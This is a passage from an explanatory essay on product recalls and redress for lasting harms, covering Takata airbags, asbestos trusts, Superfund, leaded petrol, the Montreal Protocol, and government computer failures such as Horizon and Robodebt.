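The Firestone case led directly to new legislation. In August 2000 Firestone recalled 6.5 million tyres, many of them fitted to Ford Explorers, because the tread could peel off at speed and the vehicle could roll over. NHTSA eventually linked the tyres to 271 deaths. Ford had already been replacing tyres in Saudi Arabia and Venezuela, but no rule required it to tell American regulators. An analyst at the insurer State Farm had noticed the pattern in claims and alerted NHTSA in 1998, two years before the agency opened an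 investigation.

The TREAD Act, which Congress passed in October 2000, requires manufacturers to tell NHTSA about safety recalls they conduct abroad and to send it early-warning data every quarter. The data include claims of death and injury, counts of consumer complaints and warranty repairs, and reports from the manufacturers' own staff and dealers. Reporting began in 2003. The system resembles drug monitoring, except that much of the information comes from the company's own files.

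A defect in General Motors (GM) cars soon showed that collecting the data was not enough. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars could slip out of the "run" position if the driver's knee knocked the key or the key ring was heavy. The engine then cut out and the airbags lost power, so they might not inflate in a crash. GM engineers knew by 2005 that the switch could slip, but the company treated stalling as an inconvenience rather than a safety defect. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch without changing its part number, which confused later investigators. NHTSA staff considered an investigation in 2007 and 2010, but the agency decided against it both times.

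GM began the recall in February 2014 and eventually extended it to 2.6 million cars. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. NHTSA fined GM $35 million, then the legal maximum, and in 2015 the company agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case. That year Congress passed a law that raised the maximum civil penalty to $105 million, banned large rental companies from renting out cars under recall, and required NHTSA to publish recall completion rates. These changes made hiding a defect more expensive but did little about NHTSA's failure to recognise a pattern in records it already had.

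### Takata airbags

The Takata recall is the largest in American history. Takata, a Japanese supplier, used ammonium nitrate to inflate its airbags in a crash. After years of heat and humidity, the chemical breaks down and burns too fast, which can burst the inflator's metal canister and throw fragments at the people in the car. The harm was latent, since a new inflator could pass every test and become lethal a decade later. Fortune (2022) reported that most of the deaths and injuries had been in warmer states.

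Honda first recalled about 4,000 cars in 2008, when Takata blamed a manufacturing error in particular batches. Further recalls followed, many limited to humid regions. In November 2014 NHTSA demanded nationwide recalls. Takata objected that these would worsen the shortage of replacement parts and could lead to deaths by diverting parts from the cars most at risk. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that only about 6% of the affected vehicles had been repaired, and that four people had died in the United States and one in Malaysia.

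Takata had a point about the parts, though it was also protecting itself. In 2015 NHTSA took a course that answered both concerns: it extended the recall across the country but made manufacturers supply the riskiest cars first. It divided the country into three zones by heat and humidity and phased in the recalls by the age of the car, as NHTSA describes:

| Date of defect report | Hot, humid states (e.g. Florida, Texas) | Intermediate states (e.g. Ohio, Virginia) | Cooler states (e.g. New York, Maine) |
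|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 2011 models and older | 2008 and older | 2004 and older |
| December 2016 | 2012 and older | 2009 and older | 2008 and older |
| December 2017 | 2013 and older | 2010 and older | 2009 and older |
| December 2018 | All remaining | All remaining | All remaining |

NHTSA also sorted the vehicles into 12 priority groups. Manufacturers had to have enough parts for the first group by March 2016 and for the last by September 2020.

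Some manufacturers offered a new airbag of the same defective design as an interim remedy. The inflators became dangerous with age, so a new one lowered the risk for several years. Owners who accepted one were still entitled to a permanent replacement, but had lower priority for it. NHTSA told most owners not to disable the old airbag while they waited, because it was far more likely to save them than to hurt them.

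Owners of the most dangerous cars were advised to stop driving them. Manufacturers offered towing and loan cars to owners of certain 2006 Ford Rangers, and the share repaired rose from 6% in January 2018 to 82% in October. NHTSA reported that the share reached 96% among the riskiest Hondas, which dated from 2001 to 2003. Repairs were slower in the rest of the campaign. NHTSA had set a target of nearly 20 million repairs by the end of 2017, and SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Regulators Slam Low Takata Air Bag Recall Rate by Carmakers* (2018) reported that carmakers missed it by more than 7 million. By January 2020 they had replaced about 36 million airbags and 15.9 million remained, according to Axios (2020). The completion rate had reached almost 80% when GAO published its audit in 2024. Because the recall grew from 23.4 million airbags in late 2015 to about 67 million, the percentages understate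 how much work dealers did.

Some owners never responded. In November 2022 Stellantis, which owns Chrysler and Dodge, told drivers of 276,000 older cars to stop using them. Free repairs had been available for those cars since 2015, and the company said it had tried many times to reach the owners. In February 2026 its American subsidiary extended the warning to all its remaining unrepaired vehicles, about 225,000, according to NHTSA's *Consumer Alert*. Up to 30% of vehicles with Takata airbags were what manufacturers call unreachable, a category that includes cars exported without records or rusting on private land. Since 2022, manufacturers have also been able to ask NHTSA to classify an owner as unresponsive or as having refused the repair. This can lower the official count of outstanding airbags even though those airbags have not been replaced.

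NHTSA has confirmed 28 deaths from Takata's airbags in the United States, where at least 400 people have reported injuries. Takata pleaded guilty to fraud in 2017 for giving carmakers false test data and agreed to pay $1 billion, including $850 million for the carmakers and $125 million for people injured by the airbags. The company filed for bankruptcy a few months later.

### How many owners recalls reach

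Takata's eventual completion rate was better than average because of years of pressure that ordinary recalls do not get. NHTSA found that, by the fifth quarterly report, major manufacturers had repaired 61% of the cars they recalled between 2010 and 2022. The annual rate ranged from 52% for recalls begun in 2015 to 69% for those begun in 2022. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives a slightly higher average of 65.8% for vehicle recalls from 2012 to 2022.

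A car's age makes the biggest difference to the repair rate, which is about 87% for cars up to three years old. Their owners still visit franchised dealers for servicing and warranty work, and the dealer usually knows how to contact them. Later the car is sold, perhaps several times, and its owner goes to an independent garage. In older recalls, the owner or the owner's address changes each year for up to 30% of the unrepaired cars. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with outstanding recalls might not be getting its letters.

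Recalls also reach more vehicles when the repair is available sooner, roughly 80% when it is ready within 60 days compared with about 50% when owners have to wait a year. Some of that gap may reflect the Takata recalls, which involved old cars and a shortage of parts. Still, of the 13 possible predictors NHTSA tested, delay was one of the three most useful, along with the age of the oldest car and the manufacturer.

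Owners who get a recall letter may not understand or believe it. In interviews about the Takata recall, many owners thought the airbag might simply fail to inflate, and some took the letter for a scam or a sales pitch. In a 2018 survey, 40% of owners gave inconvenience as their main reason for not getting the repair. Someone who needs the car for work can lose a day's pay getting it repaired, even though the repair is free.

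Owners were more likely to get repairs when the message came from an organisation they trusted. Letters from state motor vehicle departments produced two to three times the repair rate of the manufacturers' own notices. When Virginia's road-toll operator emailed about 37,000 customers, the rate was eight to ten times that of other methods. It is hard to tell from these multiples how many cars were fixed, because the starting rates may have been very low. The pilots were also not designed as controlled experiments, and NHTSA acknowledges that there is no body of peer-reviewed research on which messages work. Sending mechanics to people's homes also helped, as did working with car auctions, where nobody has to give up a car they are using. One auction site fixed about 90% of the recalled vehicles that passed through it.

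Some governments make owners responsible for getting recalled cars repaired. Germany can withdraw a car's registration if the owner ignores a recall. Australia refused to register cars with unrepaired Takata airbags, and NHTSA, the American regulator, credits this for the country's 99.9% completion rate. NHTSA is wary of copying the policy because older cars more often belong to poorer households that may have no other transport. Refusing registration would probably be fairer if manufacturers first had to offer repairs at the owner's home or a loan car.

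For consumer goods, Williams (2018), in *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report*, gives a completion rate of 65% across 865 cases closed between fiscal years 2014 and 2016. This is close to the figure for cars, but it includes products that manufacturers, distributors and shops still had in stock. Those are much easier to recover than products already sold, so the average shows little about how many dangerous products remained in homes. The official rate can also understate how many dangerous products are gone, because GAO points out that it counts only refunds, replacements and repairs. It therefore leaves out cheap products that people throw away after hearing about the recall.

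Direct contact with buyers was the most effective form of recall notice in the CPSC's data, as it is for cars. But there is no national register of who owns household products such as toasters, and many buyers never fill in the registration card that comes with a product. Retailers could help by offering to register products at the checkout.

### How much harm a recall prevents

A completion rate does not show how much harm a recall prevents, which also depends on whether the repair works and how much of the harm has already happened. If r is the share of units reached and repaired, e the share of those repairs that work, and f the share of the product's total harm that is still to come, then

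share of total harm prevented = r × e × f

With r = 70%, e = 90% and f = 60%, the recall prevents 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.378, or about 38% of the total harm. Raising the completion rate to 85% would increase this to 46%. Acting earlier, when 90% of the harm was still to come, would increase it to 57% at the original completion rate. GM's years of delay led to deaths that no later recall could prevent, however many owners responded.

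The formula assumes that every unit is equally dangerous and that all the repairs happen at once, but neither was true of Takata. Suppose a fifth of the cars account for four-fifths of the remaining harm. If dealers repair 50% of those cars and 75% of the others, the overall completion rate is still 70%, but the recall reaches only 55% of the remaining harm and prevents about 30% of the total. If they repair 90% of the more dangerous cars and 65% of the others, the completion rate is also 70%, but the recall prevents about 46% of the total. This difference is a good argument for NHTSA's priority groups. An average completion rate can also make a recall look more effective than it is if age makes the defect worse and the cars missed are mostly old.

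### Voluntary and mandatory recalls

Regulators prefer voluntary recalls, in which a company agrees to recall a product without a formal order. "Voluntary" is slightly misleading, because a company that knows of a serious hazard already has a legal duty to report it.

The CPSC's main argument for cooperating with companies is speed. The commission must usually offer a hearing before it can order a recall, and the company can then go to court. From 2010 until GAO's 2020 audit, the commission brought only six cases seeking mandatory recalls. Most took more than a year, and one took almost seven years. The product can stay on sale during a case unless the commission obtains a separate court order. By contrast, 131 investigations between 2016 and 2019 ended in voluntary action. Companies also know who their distributors are and may have customers' addresses, so their cooperation is useful even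 when the government could order a recall.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to mandatory recalls. The six cases involved companies that had refused to cooperate, so they were likely to be difficult under any system. They were also slow partly because Congress requires hearings and allows appeals. The figures support negotiating under the current law, but they do not show that a regulator with faster emergency powers would do worse. Voluntary recalls could also be slow. In 78 of the 131 cases, CPSC staff took more than three months to reach a preliminary finding of a hazard, although the agency itself caused some of that delay.

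Critics argue that companies use the negotiations to delay and to soften the message. Companies have a financial motive, because their share prices usually fall when they announce a recall. *Product Recall*, by Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, reviews studies that found falls of between 0.24% and 17.36%, although a few studies found no effect or even a gain. The law also gives companies some control over what the public hears. Before naming a product as hazardous, the CPSC must let the company comment on the accuracy of the information, with at least 15 days to respond for a press release. Officials told GAO that this can delay agreement on the wording of a recall notice.

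In December 2018, Peloton began receiving reports that its Tread+ treadmill was pulling people and objects under the back of the machine. By the time it reported the problem to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, it had more than 150 reports, including one of a child's death. In April 2021 the commission warned the public without the company's agreement. Peloton disputed the warning, but 18 days later it agreed to a recall and apologised for not acting sooner. In 2023 it agreed to pay a penalty of about $19 million for late reporting and for distributing recalled treadmills. The public warning seems to have led to a recall much faster than a mandatory recall case would have, since such a case might have taken years.

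The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, makes a similar complaint about NHTSA, accusing it of a "hands-off approach" and of failing to enforce its own reporting deadlines. NHTSA has since imposed some large penalties. In November 2024 Ford agreed to a $165 million penalty for recalling cars with faulty rear-view cameras too slowly and for giving the agency inaccurate recall information. Ford had to pay only $65 million immediately, and the rest was deferred or set aside for improvements to its safety systems. The full penalty was less than 0.1% of the company's revenue that year.

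Managers may worry more about prosecution. In November 2023 a Los Angeles jury convicted two executives who had sold Chinese-made dehumidifiers and failed to report promptly that the machines could catch fire. They were the first individuals convicted of breaking the reporting duty that Congress created in 1972.

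## Asbestos, leaded petrol and toxic waste: harm that outlasts the product, from 1970

A dehumidifier that might catch fire is harmless once unplugged, but asbestos can cause cancer decades after somebody last breathed in the fibres, and buried chemicals can poison families who never used the product they came from. Taking such products off sale prevents some new exposure, but somebody still has to compensate the people who fall ill later and clean up the material left behind.

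### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fire-resistant mineral that manufacturers put in insulation, floor tiles, roofing and car brakes. Doctors knew as early as 1900 that it caused asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, according to GAO's *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011). By 1960 they had also linked it to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, chest or abdomen that typically kills within two years of diagnosis. American consumption nevertheless kept rising until 1973. Estimates of how many Americans were exposed range from 27 million to 100 million.

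Mesothelioma usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure to asbestos. In the United States, it peaked at about 2,500 new cases a year in the early 2000s, about three decades after asbestos consumption peaked. The delay made the danger easy to ignore, because a factory's workers could look healthy for years. Some manufacturers also hid what they knew, according to evidence that plaintiffs' lawyers produced in the first successful lawsuits.

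Asbestos bans came very late. Britain outlawed blue and brown asbestos in 1985 and white asbestos, the most common kind, in 1999, a century after a British factory inspector had described the harm. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to ban most asbestos products in 1989, but a federal appeals court threw out most of the rule two years later because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. The EPA banned white asbestos, the only kind still imported, in 2024, and gave some chemical plants up to 12 years to stop using it. The link to cancer was clear by 1960, 39 years before Britain banned white asbestos and 64 years before the United States did. Lawsuits and falling demand had ended most American use long before the 2024 ban.

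### How asbestos trusts pay people who are not yet ill

By 2011 about 100 American companies had gone bankrupt at least partly because of asbestos claims. In an ordinary bankruptcy, the creditors who have already come forward divide what is left, which would leave nothing for a worker whose cancer appears 20 years later.

In 1994 Congress wrote into law an arrangement that some companies facing asbestos claims were already using. The bankrupt company puts assets into a trust, and a court orders everyone with an asbestos claim against the company, now or in future, to apply to the trust instead. The company can then keep operating free of those claims. The law also requires a representative for future claimants. This representative must generally agree to any major change in how the trust pays.

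A claimant sends in medical records and evidence of exposure. The second can be hard to find after several decades, so trusts may accept Social Security records or testimony from former colleagues. Each disease has a scheduled value, and the trust pays a percentage of it:

payment percentage = (assets + expected earnings) / scheduled value of all present and expected claims

Suppose a trust has $1 billion, including expected earnings, and expects claims worth $4 billion. It pays 25%, so a patient whose disease has a scheduled value of $100,000 gets $25,000. After the trust has settled $2 billion of claims for $500 million, the trustees realise that another $3 billion of claims will arrive, rather than $2 billion. The remaining $500 million covers 16.7% of that, so the next patient with the same disease gets about $16,700.

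The trust that compensates victims of Johns-Manville, once the largest American asbestos company, began by paying claims in full, but it ran short of money within two years and later paid 10% of each claim's value, then 5%. *Dubious Distribution*, a report from the Institute for Legal Reform, found that 21 of the 35 trusts operating in early 2008 later cut their payment rates to an average of 60% of that year's level. The institute belongs to the US Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for the companies being sued, but the figure is consistent with how the trusts work. The report also found that most trusts set no limit on lawyers' fees, which can take 40% or more of a payment.

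GAO found rates from 1.1% to 100% and cited a median of 25%. By the end of 2010, the trusts had paid $17.5 billion on about 3.3 million claims, or about $5,300 each. That average understates what many patients received, because one person can claim from several trusts and also sue companies that are still solvent. Those companies want the trusts to disclose more about individual payments, partly so that courts can deduct them from damages. Claimants' lawyers object that this would expose private information, which defendants can already get by subpoena.

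### Love Canal and the Superfund law

Asbestos victims could at least sue the companies that had made the product, but it was often unclear who should pay for harm from toxic waste. Between 1942 and 1953, Hooker Chemical dumped about 21,000 tons of chemical waste in Love Canal, an abandoned canal in Niagara Falls, New York. It covered the site and sold it to the local school board for $1, with a warning in the deed. The board built a school there, and a neighbourhood grew around it. In the 1970s, after heavy rain and snow, chemicals seeped into gardens and basements. President Carter declared an emergency at the site in 1978, and more than 900 families eventually moved out.

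Congress responded in December 1980 with the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, known as Superfund. It lets EPA clean up a site and recover the cost from the responsible parties, or order them to do the work. Responsible parties include the site's present owner, anyone who owned or ran it when the waste was dumped, companies that arranged to dispose of their waste there, and hauliers who chose the site.

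Liability under the US Superfund law is unusual in three ways. It is strict, so EPA does not have to prove carelessness, and a company cannot use the development-risk defence that nobody could have known of the danger. It is retroactive, so it covers waste that companies dumped before 1980, even if dumping it was legal at the time. Courts have also generally made it joint and several, so EPA can recover the entire cleanup cost from any one party unless that party can show a reasonable way to divide the harm.

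Suppose three companies contaminated a site that costs $30 million to clean up, and the largest polluter is bankrupt with nothing left.

| | Share of the waste | Pays if each company owes only its own share | Pays under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A (bankrupt) | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Company B | 30% | $9 million | $18 million |
| Company C | 20% | $6 million | $12 million |
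| The public | – | $15 million | $0 |

The last column assumes that B and C split A's share in proportion to their own. EPA could instead demand all $30 million from C, which would then have to sue B for its part. If B also went bankrupt, C would pay the whole cost, though it sent only a fifth of the waste. EPA often settles for less, and may cover some of a bankrupt company's share.

The public does sometimes pay for the cleanup. A pesticide distributor in Arvin, California contaminated its site, part of which it leased from two railway companies, and then went out of business. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that the railways owed only 9% of the cost, because the trial judge had found a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. The state and federal governments had to pay most of the rest.

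If no responsible party can pay for a cleanup, EPA uses the trust fund that gave the Superfund law its nickname, and the state usually contributes 10% of the construction cost. Taxes on oil and chemicals originally financed the fund. The taxes lapsed in 1995, and general taxpayers covered more of the cost until Congress restored them in 2021 and 2022.

### The argument over retroactive liability

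Defenders of Superfund argue that the companies that saved money by dumping waste should pay before the public does. EPA says responsible parties have paid for about 70% of clean-up work. The threat of liability also gives companies a strong reason to handle waste carefully. That is a good argument for strict liability for future waste, but it does less to justify retroactive liability, because a law can't deter dumping that has already happened.

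Critics object that companies can have to pay for conduct that was legal at the time, and for other companies' waste. In 2002 Congress exempted many parties that had contributed only tiny amounts of waste, conceding that the original law had reached too far.

Litigation was also expensive. The research institute RAND found in 1992 that 88% of the money insurers spent on Superfund had gone to legal and other transaction costs, largely in disputes over who was covered. For very large industrial companies, the figure was 21%. The insurers' figure may not be typical of later years, because it dates from the 1980s, when courts had yet to settle how old insurance policies applied.

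Clean-up has been slow. At the end of 2024 about 1,340 sites were on the national priority list, and EPA had removed only about 460 since the programme began. The number of removals somewhat understates progress, because EPA had finished building the clean-up works at more than 1,200 sites, some of which will need to pump and treat groundwater for decades.

The delay matters for health. In a study of births in five large states, Currie, Greenstone and Moretti found that living within two kilometres of a Superfund site before its clean-up was associated with a 20% to 25% higher risk of birth defects. Paying for clean-up entirely through taxes would avoid much of the litigation, but sites would then have to compete for money in every budget. Joint and several liability seems worth keeping where a few large polluters remain, but it works badly at a municipal dump with hundreds of small contributors.

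### PFAS

Superfund now covers PFOA and PFOS, the two best-known "forever chemicals", or PFAS. PFAS are a large family of compounds that break down extremely slowly and build up in people's bodies. Manufacturers used them in non-stick coatings, stain-proof fabrics and firefighting foam. EPA designated PFOA and PFOS as hazardous substances in a rule that took effect in July 2024, the first time it had used its power to add a substance to the Superfund list directly.

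Industry groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce sued, arguing among other things that EPA had underestimated the cost. In September 2025 the Trump administration decided to defend the rule, and on August 18, 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington unanimously upheld it. The law covers substances that "may present substantial danger", and the judges held that EPA did not have to be certain of harm. The risk must still be "serious and real, not hypothesized", according to Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS*.

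Estimates of the cost of designating PFOS and PFOA as hazardous substances differ widely. EPA put the extra cost to responsible parties at $10.3 million to $51.7 million a year, but only for sites on the national priority list. Marten Law's *EPA's PFOS, PFOA Hazardous Substances Designations Upheld* (2026) puts the cost to public and private clients at billions of dollars, including state clean-ups and private lawsuits. The firm sells advice on limiting such liability, so it has a reason to stress the larger number. The court thought a reliable forecast was nearly impossible because the cost depends so heavily on what EPA decides at each site.

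The fairness objection is stronger for PFAS than for most chemical dumps. Water utilities received PFAS in the water they treat, and farmers spread contaminated sewage sludge they took for ordinary fertiliser. Federal rules required airports to stock firefighting foam that contained PFAS. EPA (2025) calls the utilities and others like them "passive receivers" and says that only Congress can fully protect them. Its current policy is not to pursue public water systems, local fire departments, publicly owned airports or farms that used sludge. Other polluters can still sue these groups for a contribution to cleanup costs, and bills to exempt the groups have failed so far.

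The ruling matters beyond PFAS because it reaffirms that EPA can regulate before the science is certain. *EPA Still Has Authority to Regulate in the Face of Uncertainty* (Jaffe, 2026) traces that authority to *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, a 1976 case about lead in petrol.

### Leaded petrol: one country at a time

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In 1924, five workers making the additive at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning. Public health experts warned in 1925 that exhaust fumes would spread lead through cities, but a government committee found no good grounds for a ban and asked for more research. The lead and car industries paid for most of this research over the next four decades.

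The United States began to restrict lead in petrol in the 1970s, at first partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers were starting to fit to reduce other pollution. Americans' average blood lead level fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, an unusually clear sign that the correction had worked. The full ban for road vehicles took effect only in 1996.

Japan had phased out leaded petrol by 1986, and the European Union banned it from 2000. In 2002, when the United Nations began a campaign to end its use, drivers could still buy it in 117 countries. Algeria was the last country to stop selling it, in July 2021, almost a century after the New Jersey deaths.

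No treaty set a deadline, so each government had to press its own refiners to change, and they needed new equipment to raise octane without lead. Companies selling the lead additive also had an incentive to keep their last markets, and Innospec, the main remaining producer, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it. Lead from old exhaust fumes is still in roadside soil, where children can swallow it, and in the bones of people who breathed it. Many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

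### The Montreal Protocol: limits that governments can tighten

Midgley also helped invent chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and aerosol cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks harmful ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later.

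The first version of the Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, which would not have saved the ozone layer. But it also required expert panels to review the evidence at least every four years, and it let governments tighten the limits on any listed chemical at their annual meetings. They normally do this by consensus, but a two-thirds majority can decide if consensus fails. The new limits then bind every member without further ratification, whereas adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each country must ratify. In 1990 governments agreed that rich countries would stop producing CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996.

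Substitutes made this affordable. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had the money to develop replacements and could expect to sell them once a ban removed the cheaper CFCs. The treaty also barred members from trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a country that refused to join would lose suppliers and customers. Developing countries got extra time to comply, as well as money from a shared fund. The treaty's Ozone Secretariat reported that in November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for the fund for the next three years, including $335 million left unspent from earlier rounds.

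The trade rules, the fund and the power to adjust the limits probably account for much of the difference between CFCs and leaded petrol, though a comparison of two cases cannot separate their effects. Substitutes alone cannot explain the difference, because refiners also had other ways to raise octane. Lead should have been the easier problem, since few companies made the additive and a country that banned leaded petrol protected its own children at once, while most of the benefit of banning CFCs went to the rest of the world.

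Independent measurement also helped expose unreported emissions. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Scientists used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after Chinese authorities acted. There is now a similar gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. At the November meeting governments asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements, but they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

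The substitutes needed correcting as well. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) do not deplete ozone, but many of them strongly warm the climate. In 2016 governments agreed to cut back HFCs, which should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, but the ozone layer will take most of this century to recover because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives 2040 as the expected date for ozone to return to 1980 levels over most of the world, and 2066 over Antarctica. ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reported a setback, but NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, attributed the hole's size to the weather and said that recovery was still on track. Leaks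 from factories that still use some of these chemicals as raw materials are a more serious concern. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that these leaks, together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to ten years.

### The "Late lessons" reports and the problem of hindsight

The European Environment Agency's two-volume study *Late lessons from early warnings* examines how governments responded to signs of danger from asbestos, CFCs, leaded petrol and other hazards. The first volume, published in 2001, covered 14 cases and drew 12 lessons, and the second followed in 2013. The study's main conclusion is that governments often had credible warnings and acted far too late. It recommends the precautionary principle, which means acting against a serious possible harm before there is proof.

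An obvious objection is that the agency chose its cases knowing how they had turned out. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reported that the agency told contributors to the first volume to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times". That makes the judgment of each case fairer, but it doesn't correct for how the agency picked the cases.

Invented numbers can illustrate the problem. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 new products turn out to be seriously harmful, and that early warnings preceded 45 of those 50 but also 190 of the 950 safe products. Somebody who studies only the disasters will find that 90% came with a warning. But a regulator who hears a new warning has only a 19% chance that it is right, because only 45 of the 235 warnings were. Acting on every warning could still be sensible if preventing one disaster was worth more than about four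 needless restrictions (190/45 = 4.2). To decide, the regulator needs to know about the false alarms, and the first volume did not include any.

The agency had asked industry representatives for examples while preparing that volume and found none suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics had called over-regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action and scientists later had high confidence that the suspected risk was not real. Four cases met this definition. One was the 1976 American campaign to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu. The campaign reached 40 million people and caused some deaths, but the expected epidemic never came. About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled.

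Hansen and Tickner's count cannot support their conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. If half of the roughly 29 unsettled cases proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about 19, or 22% of the 88 cases. Their definition also leaves out alarms that did damage without leading to regulation, an omission that a critic published by Cambridge Network objected to. For example, the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine does not count because no government restricted the vaccine, even though many British parents refused it. The 88 cases also came mostly from a handful of books by critics of regulation, so they are not a fair sample of precautionary decisions. The review does show that many of those critics' favourite examples were poor ones.

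The hindsight objection is much weaker against the individual cases. By 1960, for example, governments knew enough about asbestos to restrict it.

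## Government computer systems: reversing wrong decisions, from 1999

A wrong official decision can also outlast the system that produced it. Switching off a government computer that made an honest shopkeeper look like a thief does not quash her conviction or return the savings she paid to cover a loss that never happened. Since 2017, governments in Michigan, Australia, the Netherlands and Britain have each tried to provide redress for thousands of people at once.

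### The Post Office's Horizon system

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, in British branches in about September 1999. The Post Office made postmasters, who run most branches as independent businesses, cover any shortfall. Bugs in Horizon sometimes made the accounts show a loss when no money was missing. In 2015 the screen froze at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, while a postmistress was recording a transfer of £8,000. When she pressed the key again, Horizon recorded the transfer four times, which made the branch appear to be £24,000 short.

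The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that Horizon could produce false losses. Postmasters complained almost as soon as it arrived, but the Post Office insisted for two decades that the data were accurate. It held thousands of people liable for losses that had never happened, and courts across the UK convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, and such evidence was mostly in Fujitsu's error logs, which postmasters could not see. Families have attributed at least 13 suicides to the false shortfalls, though the inquiry could not establish the cause of each death.

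The proof came from a lawsuit by about 555 postmasters, whose lawyers eventually obtained the logs. In December 2019, 20 years after the rollout began, a High Court judge found that bugs had caused false shortfalls. The Post Office paid the group £57.75 million, but legal costs and litigation funders took a large part of such settlements, according to *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026). The government later set up a scheme to pay the same people again.

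By July 31, 2026, the Horizon schemes had paid a total of £1,666 million to more than 13,300 claimants, according to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). Lloyd (2026), in *Post Office scandal*, put the total above £1.7 billion by October, with 87% of claims settled. Taxpayers have funded the schemes, and in June a House of Commons committee urged Fujitsu to make an interim payment "immediately", according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

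### Robodebt's averaging error

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong because of bad arithmetic rather than a software bug. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures generally covered a whole year. The human services department divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

For example, a person might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose their job and earn nothing in the second half. Under a simplified version of the Australian rules, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

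| Per fortnight | Six months in work | Six months without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income according to averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit the person correctly received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | Not claimed | A$50 |

Averaging makes it look as if the department overpaid the person A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights without work, so they would get a demand for A$5,850 that they did not owe.

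Averaging gives the right answer for people whose pay never changes. It can also work for people who claim all year and whose pay stays within the range where each extra dollar cuts their benefit by 50 cents, because the errors cancel out. It fails badly for people who move in and out of work, who are among the most likely to claim unemployment benefits.

Staff had previously checked many of these mismatches with employers. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt, which could mean finding payslips from as far back as 2010–11. The scheme started in July 2015, although a government lawyer had warned in 2014 that averaging did not appear to fit the law. By the end of 2016 it was under heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Tribunals rejected averaging in many individual cases, according to Community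 Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each ruling settled only one person's debt, so the department could keep using averaging after it lost.

The robodebt scheme ended in November 2019, when the government conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had seized. By then the scheme had claimed A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It had collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them.

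In 2020 the government reduced every averaging-based debt to zero and settled a class action. The New Daily (2023) reports that the settlement was worth A$1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds of people's own money and the cancellation of debts they had never owed. Only A$112 million was compensation, or less than A$300 each if divided among the 381,000. A royal commission then uncovered how much officials had known about the legal problem. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's verdict that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The claimants' lawyers used the new evidence to reopen the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

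### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. From 2013 it used a risk-scoring model, trained on past cases, to choose which applications its staff should check. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which could make foreign parents more likely to be checked. Officials did much of the damage after an application was selected. If they found a fault as small as a missing signature, or a parent who had not paid the full personal contribution, they could demand back the whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. Other families came under suspicion through fraud investigations of their childcare agencies. Replacing the model would therefore have left much of the harm in place.

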